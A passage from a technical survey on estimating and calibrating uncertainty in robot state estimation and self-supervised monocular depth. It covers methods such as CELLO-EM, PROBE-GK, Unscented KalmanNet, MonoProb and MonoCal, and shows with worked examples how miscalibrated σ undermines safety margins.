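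The choice of readings can also bias the result. Tracking systems commonly discard readings that fall too far from the prediction, so an engineer who learns R from the rest leaves out the largest errors. For a two-dimensional measurement and an outlier test that keeps 95% of valid readings, Or calculated that the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which divides each squared innovation by its predicted variance, averages 1.685 among the kept readings instead of 2. In his simulation of 1,200 tracking runs, a filter that tuned R to restore the average to 2 estimated the noise variance at 0.797 times its true value. Correcting for the discarded readings brought the estimate to 1.042 times the true value. A smaller R also makes the outlier test stricter, which can increase the error further.

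The NIS is popular because it requires no ground truth. The equivalent measure for the filter's actual errors, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), does require it, and the two can disagree. With Or's correction, the NIS was close to its ideal value, but the NEES was 4.40 instead of the ideal 4. A filter's predicted uncertainty can therefore be about right for its sensor readings but too low for its estimate of where the robot is.

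### CELLO-EM: alternating between path and noise

These calculations give one R for a whole recording, but a gate needs a σ for each reading. *CELLO-EM* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2013) gives the example of a robot that measures its motion by matching successive laser scans. Near a corner, the scans determine its movement in every direction, but in a long corridor they determine its distance from the walls and give little information about how far it has moved along them.

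CELLO, which Liu and colleagues later compared with DICE, needed to know the errors of its training examples. Without ground truth, the problem is circular, because estimating the errors requires the robot's path and estimating the path requires the noise. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for such problems, starts with a guess and alternates between the two. CELLO-EM applies it as follows:

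1. The program gives every reading the same starting covariance.
2. It runs a Kalman filter forwards and then backwards through the recording, which yields the robot's estimated state x̂ at each moment and the covariance Σ of that estimate.
3. For each reading, it computes the residual r = z − Hx̂ and the matrix rrᵀ − HΣHᵀ. This is a very rough estimate of R, based on a single reading.
4. It describes each reading by a few features, such as the range of angles at which the laser hit something. It then averages the rough estimates from readings with similar features, giving more weight to closer matches. The average is the new covariance.
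5. It adjusts its measure of similarity to make the recorded data more probable.
6. It returns to step 2 with the new covariances and repeats until the results settle, usually after a few rounds.

The subtraction in step 3 is correct if x̂ is predicted without the reading z. If the filter has used z, it has moved x̂ towards the reading, so the residual is smaller than the sensor's error and the estimate's variance must be added instead. In the cart example, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.0026 m² and the residual has a variance of 0.0010 m². Their sum is the camera's true variance of 0.0036 m², but subtracting the estimate's variance from the residual's gives a negative number. The published pseudocode subtracts, although a forward and backward pass normally uses every reading. A reimplementation needs to either leave each reading out of its own estimate or change the sign.

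Vega-Brown and Roy first simulated a robot taking random steps through a room with light and dark areas. Its position sensor worked well in the light and badly in the dark, and the features were the brightness and the direction of the nearest light. They compared CELLO-EM with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which also alternates between estimating the path and estimating the noise but learns a single covariance. CELLO-EM was nearly as accurate as a filter given the true noise, and its mean error was about half that of Baum–Welch. The simulation met the method's assumptions, since the noise was Gaussian and the program was given the covariance of the robot's steps.

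A hallway test combined laser scan matching with motion estimates from a colour-and-depth camera. A longer-range laser, which could see the ends of the hallways, supplied the reference path for evaluation. The table compares CELLO-EM with fixed covariances and with two earlier formulas specific to scan matching, one of which Roy helped develop. The NEES here is averaged per state component, so its ideal value is 1.

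| Source of the covariances | Root-mean-square error | NEES |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0303 | 34.7 |
| Formula by Bachrach and colleagues | 0.0199 | 1,234 |
| Formula by Censi | 0.0323 | 6,739 |
| CELLO-EM | 0.0179 | 19.1 |

CELLO-EM was the most accurate and by far the least overconfident of the methods that vary the covariance. But its NEES of 19.1 means the squared errors averaged 19 times the variance the filter reported, so the reported σ was too small by a factor of about 4.4. If the cart's filter were that overconfident, a reported σ of 0.10 m would correspond to typical errors of about 0.44 m. Vega-Brown and Roy call the gain in consistency enormous, which is fair relative to the two formulas, but a threshold in metres on this σ would be unsafe.

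CELLO-EM has a practical advantage over older adaptive filters, which adjust R after a run of unusual innovations. Their σ lags behind any sudden change, as Vega-Brown and Roy point out. CELLO-EM predicts the covariance from the current scan, so σ can rise with the first scan in a corridor, before errors accumulate.

### PROBE-GK: how many similar examples support the estimate

*PROBE-GK* (Peretroukhin, Vega-Brown and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a stereo camera (two cameras side by side). It picks out landmarks (distinctive points) in both images and calculates their positions in space. It then looks for the camera movement that best explains where the landmarks appear in the next pair of images. The remaining mismatch for each landmark, in pixels, is its reprojection error e. Landmarks in blurred images or repetitive grass are harder to locate precisely, so PROBE-GK predicts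 a separate covariance for each landmark.

A developer first supplies a guess at the covariance and says how many observations the guess is worth. Mathematically, this is an inverse-Wishart prior, a probability distribution over covariance matrices. If the guess is R₀ and is worth n observations, the program stores n and the matrix Ψ = nR₀. It then adds the errors of earlier landmarks, each with a weight k between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the new one:

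Ψ* = Ψ + Σ k eeᵀ, n* = n + Σ k.

The similarity depends on features such as image sharpness, position in the image and, where available, the camera's measured acceleration and rotation. The estimated covariance is Ψ*/n*. Suppose the developer guesses a variance of 1 square pixel and gives that guess the weight of 10 observations. The program then finds 20 earlier landmarks, each with a weight of 0.5 and an error of 3 pixels. Ψ* is 10 + 20 × 0.5 × 9 = 100, and n* is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. The estimated variance is therefore 100/20 = 5 square pixels, so σ is about 2.2 pixels.

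The program also accounts for uncertainty in the covariance itself. Averaging over the covariances that fit the data turns the Gaussian into a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. Each landmark then contributes (n* + 1) log(1 + eᵀΨ*⁻¹e) to the loss, so a large error adds only a little more than a moderate one. As the number of similar examples grows, the loss approaches the ordinary squared error. If there are none, the covariance falls back on the developer's guess, and σ may look normal for a landmark unlike anything in the training data. A gate that used only σ would not detect this. Because n* would still be low, a developer could set a second threshold on it.

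When the true camera movement is unknown, PROBE-GK starts from an ordinary odometry estimate and computes the resulting reprojection errors. It uses those errors to estimate each landmark's noise, recalculates the movement with more weight on the reliable landmarks, updates the errors and repeats. This can work because each image pair contains many landmarks, all of which have to fit a single movement.

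Peretroukhin and colleagues trained both versions, with and without ground truth, and compared them with two fixed noise models, the second of which used a robust loss to limit the influence of outliers. The synthetic data came from a simulated camera circling among 2,000 points, and the rest came from the KITTI car recordings. The table shows the average translation error in metres.

| Test drive | Length (m) | Fixed noise | Fixed noise, robust loss | PROBE-GK with ground truth | PROBE-GK without |
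|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 180 | 3.87 | 2.49 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| City | 333 | 3.84 | 2.99 | 1.69 | 2.87 |
| Residential | 714 | 13.48 | 9.37 | 1.97 | 8.80 |
| Road | 724 | 17.69 | 9.38 | 5.24 | 8.87 |

On the synthetic data, training without ground truth worked almost as well as training with it. On the car recordings, it reduced error by only 4 to 6% relative to the robust baseline, compared with 43 to 79% for training with ground truth. Peretroukhin and colleagues suspect that real noise is more complicated than their simulated noise. They also write that it is unclear whether estimating movement and noise together is generally feasible without ground truth.

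PROBE-GK did better in a second test. The researchers drove a rover with a stereo camera five times along similar paths of about 250 m, then trained on the first drive without using GPS and tested on the other four. Each drive ended roughly where it began, so the gap between the start and end of the estimated path indicates the error. PROBE-GK reduced the average gap from 7.5 m to 3.0 m. The researchers attribute the better result to the similarity between the training and test drives, so it is more encouraging for a cart that repeats the same aisles every day than for a robot that goes somewhere new.

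Both sets of results concern the accuracy of the estimated path. Peretroukhin and colleagues compared predicted covariances with true ones only in a simulation, where the program also had the camera's true position. Noise estimates that get the relative reliability of landmarks right can improve the path even if every σ is too small by the same factor. These results therefore don't establish that σ has the correct scale, which a gate in physical units requires.

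### Three sensors and a shared error

Some robots have several sensors that measure the same thing. Suppose the cart has three rangefinders, and each reading is the true distance x plus an error eᵢ. Subtracting one reading from another removes x, so the cart can calculate the variances of the differences on an ordinary working day. Suppose they are, in square centimetres:

- 5 for sensors 1 and 2
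- 10 for sensors 1 and 3
- 13 for sensors 2 and 3

If the errors are independent, the variance of each difference is the sum of the two noise variances. This gives three equations with three unknowns:

R₁ = (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1
R₂ = (5 + 13 − 10)/2 = 4
R₃ = (10 + 13 − 5)/2 = 9

The sensors have σ values of 1, 2 and 3 cm, and nobody needed to measure a true distance. Two sensors would give only one equation for two unknowns.

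Now suppose that all three sensors also share an error c with a variance of 16, independent of the others. It might come from a bracket that flexes as the cart accelerates. Each reading becomes x + c + eᵢ, and the difference between the first two is

(x + c + e₁) − (x + c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

The shared error c cancels from every difference, so the three variances are still 5, 10 and 13 and the calculation still gives 1, 4 and 9, but the true error variances are now 17, 20 and 25. Combining the sensors makes the mismatch worse: the best weighted average of the three has an estimated σ of 0.86 cm, but its actual σ is about 4.1 cm. Agreement between the sensors therefore cannot reveal a common error, and adding more sensors with the same error does not help.

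When only two of the sensors share an error, the calculation attributes it to the third. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are behind the same dirty window and share the error of variance 16, while sensor 3 is outside. The difference variances become 5, 26 and 29, and the calculation gives sensor variances of 1, 4 and 25. A cart that weighted its sensors by these estimates would rely even more on the two behind the window.

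An engineer can detect the shared error with a reference, an extra measurement whose accuracy is already known. The reference may be needed only briefly. In one experiment from *Supervisory Measurement-Guided Noise Covariance Estimation* (2025), a vehicle's filter uses additional measurements for a 20-second calibration stage and then runs for 70 seconds with the noise values it has learned. The noise had the same parameters in both stages, which a real robot's developer can't guarantee.

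Kost and colleagues discuss a related case from timekeeping. Atomic clocks in a group can be compared only with each other, so the measurements contain phase differences and never the true time. Kost and colleagues can still estimate noise covariances, but someone has to specify the structure of the noise in advance, including which errors are independent. The three-rangefinder calculation also depended on that information, which could not be obtained from the data.

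PROBE-GK has the same problem, but with landmarks instead of sensors. The rover's calculations assume its two cameras are 25 cm apart. If a knock widened the gap to 25.5 cm, the program would place every landmark about 2% too close and underestimate every movement by the same proportion. The landmark positions would still be consistent with one another, so their reprojection errors and σ would stay the same. Returning to the starting point would not expose the fault either, because a loop scaled to 98% of its size still closes. Methods that compare a depth network with a second camera or a second network depend on independent errors for the same reason.

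### Unscented KalmanNet

A recent alternative uses a reference only during training. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, August 2026) adds two small neural networks to an unscented Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems by sending a set of sample points through the motion model to see how uncertainty spreads. NoiseNet adjusts the covariances at every step, and GainNet corrects how strongly the filter responds to each reading, to compensate for errors in the motion model.

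NoiseNet's inputs include recent readings, innovations and the filter's current state and variances. It adjusts the process noise Q before each prediction and the sensor noise R before the filter uses each reading, in both cases by scaling a baseline covariance that the developer supplies. To keep every result a valid covariance matrix, the program factors the baseline as LLᵀ and computes the new matrix as (LA)(LA)ᵀ, where A is the triangular matrix that NoiseNet outputs. At the start of training, A leaves the baseline unchanged, so the filter behaves like the ordinary one. Limits on A's diagonal entries let the variance in each direction range from one tenth to fifty times its baseline, so σ can grow about sevenfold. These limits keep the filter stable, but they also prevent NoiseNet from switching off a sensor that has failed completely.

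The training loss has two terms that require ground truth. One penalises errors in the estimated state, and the other compares the filter's variances with its actual squared errors, much like the Gaussian loss in the previous section. A third term uses only innovations. Ko and Shafieezadeh also assume that the filter has a correct model of how the sensor responds to the state, so the method does not cover a camera that has shifted on its mount.

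In a simulated radar test, about 10% of the readings contained large false jumps of the kind that reflections cause. KalmanNet, an earlier design that learns its response to readings without tracking uncertainty, had a position error of 53 m on normal readings and 355 m on false ones, almost the same as using the radar alone. Unscented KalmanNet was less accurate on normal readings, with an error of 74 m, but its error on false readings was only 93 m.

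Ko and Shafieezadeh also tested the filter on 11 indoor flights of a racing drone, each time training on ten and testing on the remaining one. A Leica tracking system supplied true positions for training and evaluation. The flights had no independent measurement of velocity, so the evaluation used velocities calculated from the smoothed positions. The table compares the ordinary filter, the new method, and Bayesian KalmanNet, which estimates uncertainty by running KalmanNet with randomly varied parameters. The NEES is again an average per state component (ideally 1), and the last column gives the interval coverage of the 95% regions.

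| Filter | Position error (m) | NEES | Coverage of 95% regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unscented filter | 0.549 | 20.34 | 2.8% |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | 0.476 | 3.31 | 53.9% |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 0.426 | 1.82 | 91.2% |

This is much better calibrated than the other two filters, though still somewhat overconfident. An NEES of 1.82 means σ is too small by a factor of about 1.35, and the true state fell outside the 95% region 8.8% of the time instead of 5%. These figures describe the filter's combined estimate of position and velocity, not the noise of a single reading. Ko and Shafieezadeh had no true sensor noise to compare with NoiseNet's R. GainNet also changes how the filter responds to readings, so a good combined estimate doesn't prove that R is right. A gate on this system should therefore use the variance of the combined estimate.

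The drone test also contains a shared error. The filter predicts the drone's motion from its accelerometer, and the velocity "readings" that correct the prediction come from integrating the same accelerometer's signal. Ko and Shafieezadeh acknowledge that the prediction and readings may share errors, which the filter's equations don't account for. Training against the Leica positions can still account for the usual size of the resulting position errors. But if the accelerometer developed a new bias after training, the bias would enter both the prediction and the reading, so it would be hard for NoiseNet to detect from the innovation.

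## Monocular depth calibrated without labels

Many robots have only an ordinary camera, so a neural network has to infer the distance at each pixel from a single image. Developers can train such a network on depths from LiDAR, a laser scanner, but these recordings are expensive. Self-supervised training replaces the true depths with a second image of the same scene, taken by the other half of a stereo camera or a moment later in a video. It works as follows:

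1. The network predicts a depth for every pixel of the first image.
2. From that depth, the camera's calibration and the movement between the two viewpoints, the program calculates where each pixel should appear in the second image.
3. It copies the colour it finds there, which gives a reconstruction of the first image.
4. It compares the reconstruction with the real first image. The difference at each pixel is the photometric error F, and training reduces it.

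The network can learn good depths this way, but training never compares a predicted depth with a true one. This is a problem when the network also has to learn σ.

### Why nothing ties σ to metres

Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, compared 11 ways of getting an uncertainty from such networks. One of them, Log, adapts the likelihood losses used with labelled data. The network outputs an uncertainty u for each pixel, and training minimises

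F/u + log u.

As with the Gaussian loss, the network minimises this loss by predicting the average error over pixels it cannot distinguish. But here the error F is a difference in colour, not a distance in metres.

Suppose a stereo camera has lenses 0.5 m apart and a focal length of 700 pixels. A surface 10 m away shifts by 700 × 0.5/10 = 35 pixels between the two images. If the network predicts 11 m, the program calculates a shift of only 31.8 pixels and copies a colour from 3.2 pixels away from the correct point. This 1 m depth error can make F large on a printed sign, where the program may copy black instead of white, but F stays close to zero on a plain white wall, where both points are the same colour.

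*MonoProb* (Marsal, Chabot and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a perfect depth map reconstructs the image with large photometric errors where the brightness changes, surfaces are reflective or the scene has very fine detail.

Training on video adds another problem, because the program has to estimate the camera's movement as well as the depths. If it doubles both, every pixel lands in the same place, so the reconstructed image doesn't change and the depths have no fixed unit. Estimating both also means that u mixes uncertainty about depth with uncertainty about movement. A stereo camera avoids these problems because the distance between its lenses is known.

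Poggi and colleagues proposed Self-Teaching to separate depth from movement. They train one network, the teacher, by image reconstruction, then train a copy to predict the teacher's depths together with an uncertainty σ. σ has the same unit as the depths, but describes how closely the copy matches the teacher. If the teacher places a glass door too far away and the copy learns to do the same, σ is small even though the depth is wrong.

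### What sparsification scores miss

Researchers mostly evaluate these uncertainties with sparsification, which removes the most uncertain 2% of an image's pixels, computes the average error of the rest, and repeats. If the uncertainty is useful, the error falls quickly as more pixels are removed. Plotting the error gives one curve, and removing the pixels with the largest true errors first gives the best possible curve. The area between the two is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and lower is better.

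The warehouse cart's five invented readings show how this works. The table gives the mean error in metres of the readings that remain.

| Readings removed | Sorted by true error | Original σ | σ halved | σ of A and E swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
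| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.220 |

Like the rank correlation, the score detects the swapped σ values but doesn't change when the column is halved. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) warns that a model can have a perfect AUSE even if it consistently underestimates its uncertainty, and also measures interval coverage. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ranking scores in general.

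Sparsification still shows how well an uncertainty estimate ranks pixels by error. On the KITTI driving recordings, Poggi and colleagues computed AUSE from the root-mean-square depth error. Log scored 0.94 when they trained on stereo pairs but 2.56 when they trained on video, where Self-Teaching did better with 2.01. They also tested the variance in predictions across eight separately trained networks as a measure of uncertainty. It ranked pixels fairly well with stereo training but no better than chance with video training. They attribute the failure to the unknown depth scale, since networks that each learn a different scale will predict different depths even where they all get the shape of the scene right.

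### MonoProb: a σ in units of depth

In MonoProb, σ is the standard deviation of a predicted depth. For each pixel, the network outputs a depth μ and a number α between 0 and 1, and σ is αμ. The program reconstructs the image once with each of nine depths, spread around μ according to σ. It averages the nine reconstructions, giving more weight to depths near μ, and compares the average with the real image. After training on video, MonoProb had an AUSE of 0.72 on KITTI, far better than Log or Self-Teaching.

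Marsal and colleagues call this σ interpretable, meaning that it estimates the expected depth error. It has the right unit, but the loss compares only images. On a plain wall, all nine depths yield the same colour, so changing σ doesn't affect the loss. Elsewhere, σ controls how much the nine reconstructions blur together, and training favours the amount of blur that best matches the image. Marsal and colleagues assume images without uniform surfaces or changes in brightness. They write that with unlimited data of that kind, the network would tend towards complete certainty. That certainty would be justified because the depths would be exact, but real images don't meet these conditions.

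Marsal and colleagues recognised that AUSE does not measure the size of σ and proposed two scores that do. Both compare σ with the absolute depth error at each pixel. ARU averages the difference relative to the true depth, while RMSU takes the root mean square of the difference in metres. However, both scores are better when σ is somewhat too small. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. The absolute errors then have a median of 0.67 m and a mean of 0.80 m. The constant σ that minimises the average difference is the median, and the one that minimises the squared difference is the mean, so the correct value of 1 m scores worse on both.

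### MonoCal: one constant from stereo

Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, measured how far off these σ values are. They divide the absolute depth error e by σ at every pixel and compute

r = median(e/σ)/0.6745.

If the errors are Gaussian and σ is correct, half of them are smaller than 0.6745σ, so r is 1. If σ is half as large as it should be, r is 2. For MonoProb on KITTI, r was 1.94. Dividing the root-mean-square error by the root mean square of σ instead gives more weight to the largest values. By that measure, MonoProb's ratio was 1.65.

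Kim and Huang evaluated 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI, and all of them had the wrong scale, with ratios from 0.6 to about 6. Three of the systems they evaluated had learned from true depths, so labels do not guarantee the right scale either.

If r is known, dividing it out is simple, but measuring e requires true depths. MonoCal, Kim and Huang's method, replaces them with depths from a stereo camera:

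1. For each of 326 validation images, a standard algorithm called semi-global matching finds corresponding points in the left and right images and calculates a depth from their shift.
2. The program rescales this depth map so that the ratio of its median to the network's is 1.
3. At each pixel, it divides the difference between the network's depth and the stereo depth by σ.
4. It takes the median of these ratios and divides it by 0.6745. The result is a constant s.
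5. From then on, it multiplies every σ by s.

The robot needs the stereo camera only for this measurement and can then work with a single image. That suits a manufacturer who puts a stereo camera on one development vehicle and a cheaper single camera on the rest.

The stereo depths contain errors too, but they don't have to be right at each pixel. The differences from stereo only have to be about as large as the true errors in the median. This held surprisingly well on KITTI, where the constant was within a factor of 1.08 of one fitted to LiDAR for 16 of the 17 estimates. The exception was a version of the mapping system OKVIS2-X designed for indoor scenes. For another version of OKVIS2-X, whose σ was too large, the constant brought the ratio from 0.66 to 0.99.

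With the constant fitted to stereo, about 2.01, MonoProb's ratio on the test images fell from 1.94 to 0.96. The constant fitted to LiDAR, 2.15, did slightly worse, with a final ratio of 0.90, because it was correct for the validation drives but too high for the test drives. The stereo constant underestimated the errors on the validation drives, which happened to bring it closer to the correct value for the test drives, so the result does not show that stereo is better than true depth. Even within KITTI, the correct constant varied by about 10% from one set of drives to another.

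### A 3σ safety margin

Suppose the cart subtracts 3σ from each distance before deciding whether it has room to drive on. The margin fails if the obstacle is nearer than μ − 3σ. With Gaussian errors and a correct σ, this happens 0.13% of the time, or about once in 740 readings.

If σ is too small by a factor of 1.94, the cart's margin is only 3/1.94 = 1.55 true standard deviations, and the margin fails on 6.1% of readings. The cart's software would still report a 3σ margin. The table gives the failure rate for several ratios of error to σ.

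| Ratio | Margin in true standard deviations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 3.13 | 0.09% |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.13% |
| 1.40 | 2.14 | 1.6% |
| 1.94 | 1.55 | 6.1% |
| 3.00 | 1.00 | 16% |

These rates hold only if errors follow a bell curve. The ratio r describes the middle of the error distribution, so it doesn't measure how often errors in the tail exceed the margin. If errors instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, r could be exactly 1 and the margin would still fail 2.3% of the time, 17 times as often as intended. Correcting the scale removes the largest known mistake, but a developer who relies on a 3σ margin also needs to count how often real errors exceed it.

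### Retraining σ on disagreement

One constant also can't correct a σ that is too small in some places and too large in others. When MonoProb's σ increased tenfold, the error increased only 5.5-fold. If a constant makes σ correct at a typical pixel, then at a pixel with one tenth of that σ, the error is about 10/5.5 = 1.8 times what σ implies, and a 3σ margin fails about 5% of the time. A gate accepts the readings with small σ, which are the ones whose errors σ understates most.

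The same problem appears with distance. In the nearest range of depths, which contains the obstacles a robot is about to hit, MonoProb's errors were more than three times σ. Multiplying σ by the constant 2.01 still leaves errors more than 1.5 times the scaled σ there, and makes σ too large at middle distances.

MonoCal therefore also retrains σ. Its target is the disagreement with a second self-supervised network of a different design, MonoViT. The retraining adds this term to the loss:

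(μ − d)²/(2σ²) + log σ,

where d is MonoViT's depth. It has the same form as the Gaussian loss for labelled data, with d in place of the true depth. The program first rescales the two depth maps to the same median, which removes the differences of unit that spoiled the groups of networks in Poggi and colleagues' tests. It also blocks the term's gradient from reaching μ, so that MonoViT influences only σ. The depths learn from the original MonoProb network, as in Self-Teaching. Retraining took 3.7 hours on one graphics card, and the robot doesn't need MonoViT afterwards.

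This disagreement is too small to use directly. The two networks' predictions are closer to each other than to LiDAR, so before any rescaling the retrained σ was even further from the right scale than MonoProb's. MonoCal measures a new constant from stereo, 2.26, and multiplies σ by it, which changes the overall scale of σ but not where it is largest.

To check the result, Kim and Huang sorted the pixels by σ into 20 equal groups, computed the ratio in each group and averaged its distance from 1. They then applied the best possible single constant and repeated the procedure with the pixels sorted by true depth. Ideally, both averages are zero.

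| σ on KITTI | Ratio (median) | Ratio (root mean square) | Deviation across σ groups | Deviation across depth groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoProb | 1.94 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| With LiDAR constant | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| With stereo constant | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Retrained, with stereo constant | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Retraining cut both deviations by a factor of about four compared with the constant alone, and the ratio in the nearest depth range fell to about 1. The depths were as accurate as before, and AUSE (now computed from relative errors) improved from 0.034 to 0.025. However, the root-mean-square ratio worsened, and by that measure the retrained σ is too large by a factor of about 1.4. Overestimating σ is safer for a gate than underestimating it, but it causes extra stops.

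Surprisingly, disagreement was a better training target for σ than ground-truth depth. When Kim and Huang trained σ on LiDAR depths, the deviation across σ groups was 0.18. Stereo depths also gave 0.18, and depths from Depth Anything V2, a large general-purpose network, gave 0.20. Giving each σ group its own constant reduced the deviation to 0.06 without any training, but left a deviation of 0.14 across depth groups.

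The gains were smaller on three other networks. On Monodepth2 and Lite-Mono, retraining roughly halved the deviation across σ groups and cut the deviation across depth groups by over 40%. MonoViT, paired here with a different network, had little to correct and improved only across σ groups. On all three, AUSE worsened by 2 to 9%. A gate with a threshold in metres would probably still benefit from retraining, but one that rejects the most uncertain 20% of readings would do slightly worse.

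### Other datasets and shared errors

Kim and Huang also tested MonoCal on two other driving datasets, Argoverse 1 and DrivingStereo, measuring a new constant on each without retraining σ. The stereo and LiDAR constants agreed less closely there than on KITTI. They suspect errors in the stereo depths, since semi-global matching makes three times as many errors on DrivingStereo as on KITTI. Such errors can explain why the two constants differ. But for MonoProb, the LiDAR constant, which doesn't depend on stereo, also failed to bring the ratio to 1. The ratio must therefore also have changed between the calibration drives and the test drives, which better stereo would not fix.

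The retrained σ still had a lower deviation across σ groups than MonoProb's σ with a LiDAR constant, at 0.17 versus 0.32 on Argoverse and 0.36 versus 0.49 on DrivingStereo. A deviation of 0.36 remains large, since it means errors in a typical group are about a third larger or smaller than σ implies.

nuScenes, another driving dataset, has no stereo pairs, so Kim and Huang reused the KITTI constant. For MonoProb this left a ratio of 1.4, at which the cart's 3σ margin would fail 1.6% of the time, 12 times the intended rate. A developer who copies a published constant is in the same position, and without stereo or LiDAR has no way of noticing.

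Like the comparison of several sensors, MonoCal depends on the two networks making different errors. Kim and Huang acknowledge that the target gives no signal where both networks make the same error.

One constant can correct for the errors two networks share only if they share them to the same extent everywhere. If their errors have the same variance v and a correlation ρ, their disagreement has a variance of 2v(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the disagreement is 0.63 times as large as the error, and a constant of 1.6 corrects it. But if ρ rises to 0.98 in front of glass, the disagreement is only 0.2 times as large. With the same constant, σ is then too small by a factor of about three, and the 3σ margin fails 16% of the time.

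That seems unlikely for two networks that both learned by reconstructing images. *UM-Depth* (Um, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies regions with little texture and moving objects as weak points of this kind of training. For example, a person who walks ahead of the cart at the same speed stays in the same place in the video, just as a very distant object would. Networks of any design can learn the wrong depth from such scenes. Semi-global matching also finds little texture to match on a plain wall, so the stereo measurement may miss some of these errors too. Stereo does avoid the problem with moving objects, because its two images are taken at the same moment.

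### Depths aligned to the truth image by image

All these ratios describe depths that the evaluation had already rescaled using ground truth. Following standard practice, Kim and Huang multiply each predicted depth map by the ratio of the true median depth to the predicted median, and multiply σ by the same factor. A robot can't do this because it doesn't know the true median depth of what it sees. *Full Surround Monodepth from Multiple Cameras* (2021) describes this rescaling as borrowing the true scale from the ground truth, which limits the use of such methods in the real world.

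*Augmenting Depth Estimation with Geospatial Context* (2021) tested Monodepth2, the network on which MonoProb builds, and found that its root-mean-square error on KITTI rose almost fourfold without the scale correction. Much of this increase comes from a difference in units, which a single factor for all images could fix. But the right factor also varies between images. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018), which introduced Monodepth2, reports that the factor has a standard deviation of 0.093, or about 9%. With one factor for the whole test set, the average relative error was 0.109, compared with 0.090 when each image had its own factor, and the single factor was still computed from the true depths.

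MonoCal's σ does not include this variation because the stereo measurement also aligns every image. Suppose the cart used such a network and the network's scale varied by 9.3% between images. At 2.40 m, that would add an error with a standard deviation of 22 cm to a σ of 6 cm. Even if the 6 cm were perfectly calibrated for aligned depths, the total standard deviation would be 23 cm, and the 18 cm margin would fail about 22% of the time. All the depths in an image would also be wrong in the same direction, so comparing neighbouring pixels would not reveal the error.

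The KITTI evaluation also barely covers the distances at which the cart works. The nearest LiDAR depth among the evaluated pixels was about 3.7 m, and three of the cart's five readings were closer than that.

Training on stereo pairs can also recover the scale, because the distance between the two cameras is known. *Self-Supervised Scale Recovery for Monocular Depth and Egomotion Estimation* (2020) instead uses the camera's known height above the ground. The method fits a plane to the ground in the predicted depth map, calculates the camera's height above that plane, and compares it with the known height. If the cart's camera is 0.50 m above the floor and the depth map implies 0.25 m, every depth should be twice as large. The method makes this correction during training, so the finished network outputs metres directly. The remaining scale error still varies from image to image, and a developer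 would have to measure it on unaligned depths and include it in σ before setting a threshold in metres.

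## What happens to calibration on new data and in changed conditions

A correction to σ made on one set of recordings may not hold on others. With MonoCal's constant from KITTI, for example, MonoProb's errors on nuScenes were 1.4 times σ. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues published a much larger test, covering 13 datasets and seven models that reconstruct scenes in 3D.

These models take several images of a scene and compute a 3D point for every pixel in a single pass. The best known are DUSt3R and VGGT. Each point comes with a confidence C, and several reconstruction programs discard all points below a fixed confidence, which makes C the basis of a gate. The confidence comes from the training loss, which for one pixel is

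L = C·e − α log C,

where e is the distance between the predicted and true points and α is a constant. For a given error, the loss is lowest at C = α/e. For pixels that the network cannot distinguish, the best C is again α divided by their average error. Inverting this gives a predicted uncertainty,

σ = α/C,

which here stands for the average error, not the standard deviation. With α = 0.2, a confidence of 4 implies an average error of 0.05. This is not 5 cm, because training divides the points of each scene by their average distance from the origin, so 0.05 means 5% of that distance. And since C is always above 1, σ can never exceed α, however wrong the point is.

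### Ranking, ratio, slope and coverage

Deng and colleagues measured four properties of this σ:

- Ranking is Spearman's correlation between σ and the error, computed within each image and over all images together.
- The average ratio is the mean of e/σ, which should be 1. They computed it separately for 14 bins of confidence.
- The slope b shows how the error grows with σ from bin to bin, according to the formula log(error) = c + b log σ. If b is 1, doubling σ goes with doubling the error.
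- Interval coverage is the share of true points that lie within the distance implied by σ, for instance the distance that should contain 90% of them.

Most models have two outputs to test, which gave 168 combinations of model, dataset and output. The median rank correlation within images was 0.43, and 166 combinations passed the audit's lenient minimum of 0.10. In half the combinations, the ranking was reversed on more than 8% of images, and in the worst one on 44%. A gate would usually remove worse points before better ones, but not in every image.

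The size of σ was much worse. It was off by a factor of 2.4 in the median combination, and intervals that should have contained 90% of the true points contained 57%. The table gives the medians for each model, and its third column runs from the least to the most confident bin.

| Model | Rank correlation within images | Ratio of error to σ | Slope | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
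| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.26 to 3.22 | 0.70 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.67 to 3.19 | 0.76 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.14 to 15.24 | 0.30 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 1.99 to 7.62 | 0.50 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.31 to 6.08 | 0.40 | 40% |
| StreamVGGT | 0.43 | 1.26 to 1.01 | 1.01 | 90% |
| VGGT | 0.21 | 0.69 to 3.67 | 0.42 | not computed |

StreamVGGT's ratios ran from 2.47 to 3.35 against ground truth. It appears to be an exception in the table, which compares it with the network whose output it learned from. VGGT's values are less certain because its α is not public.

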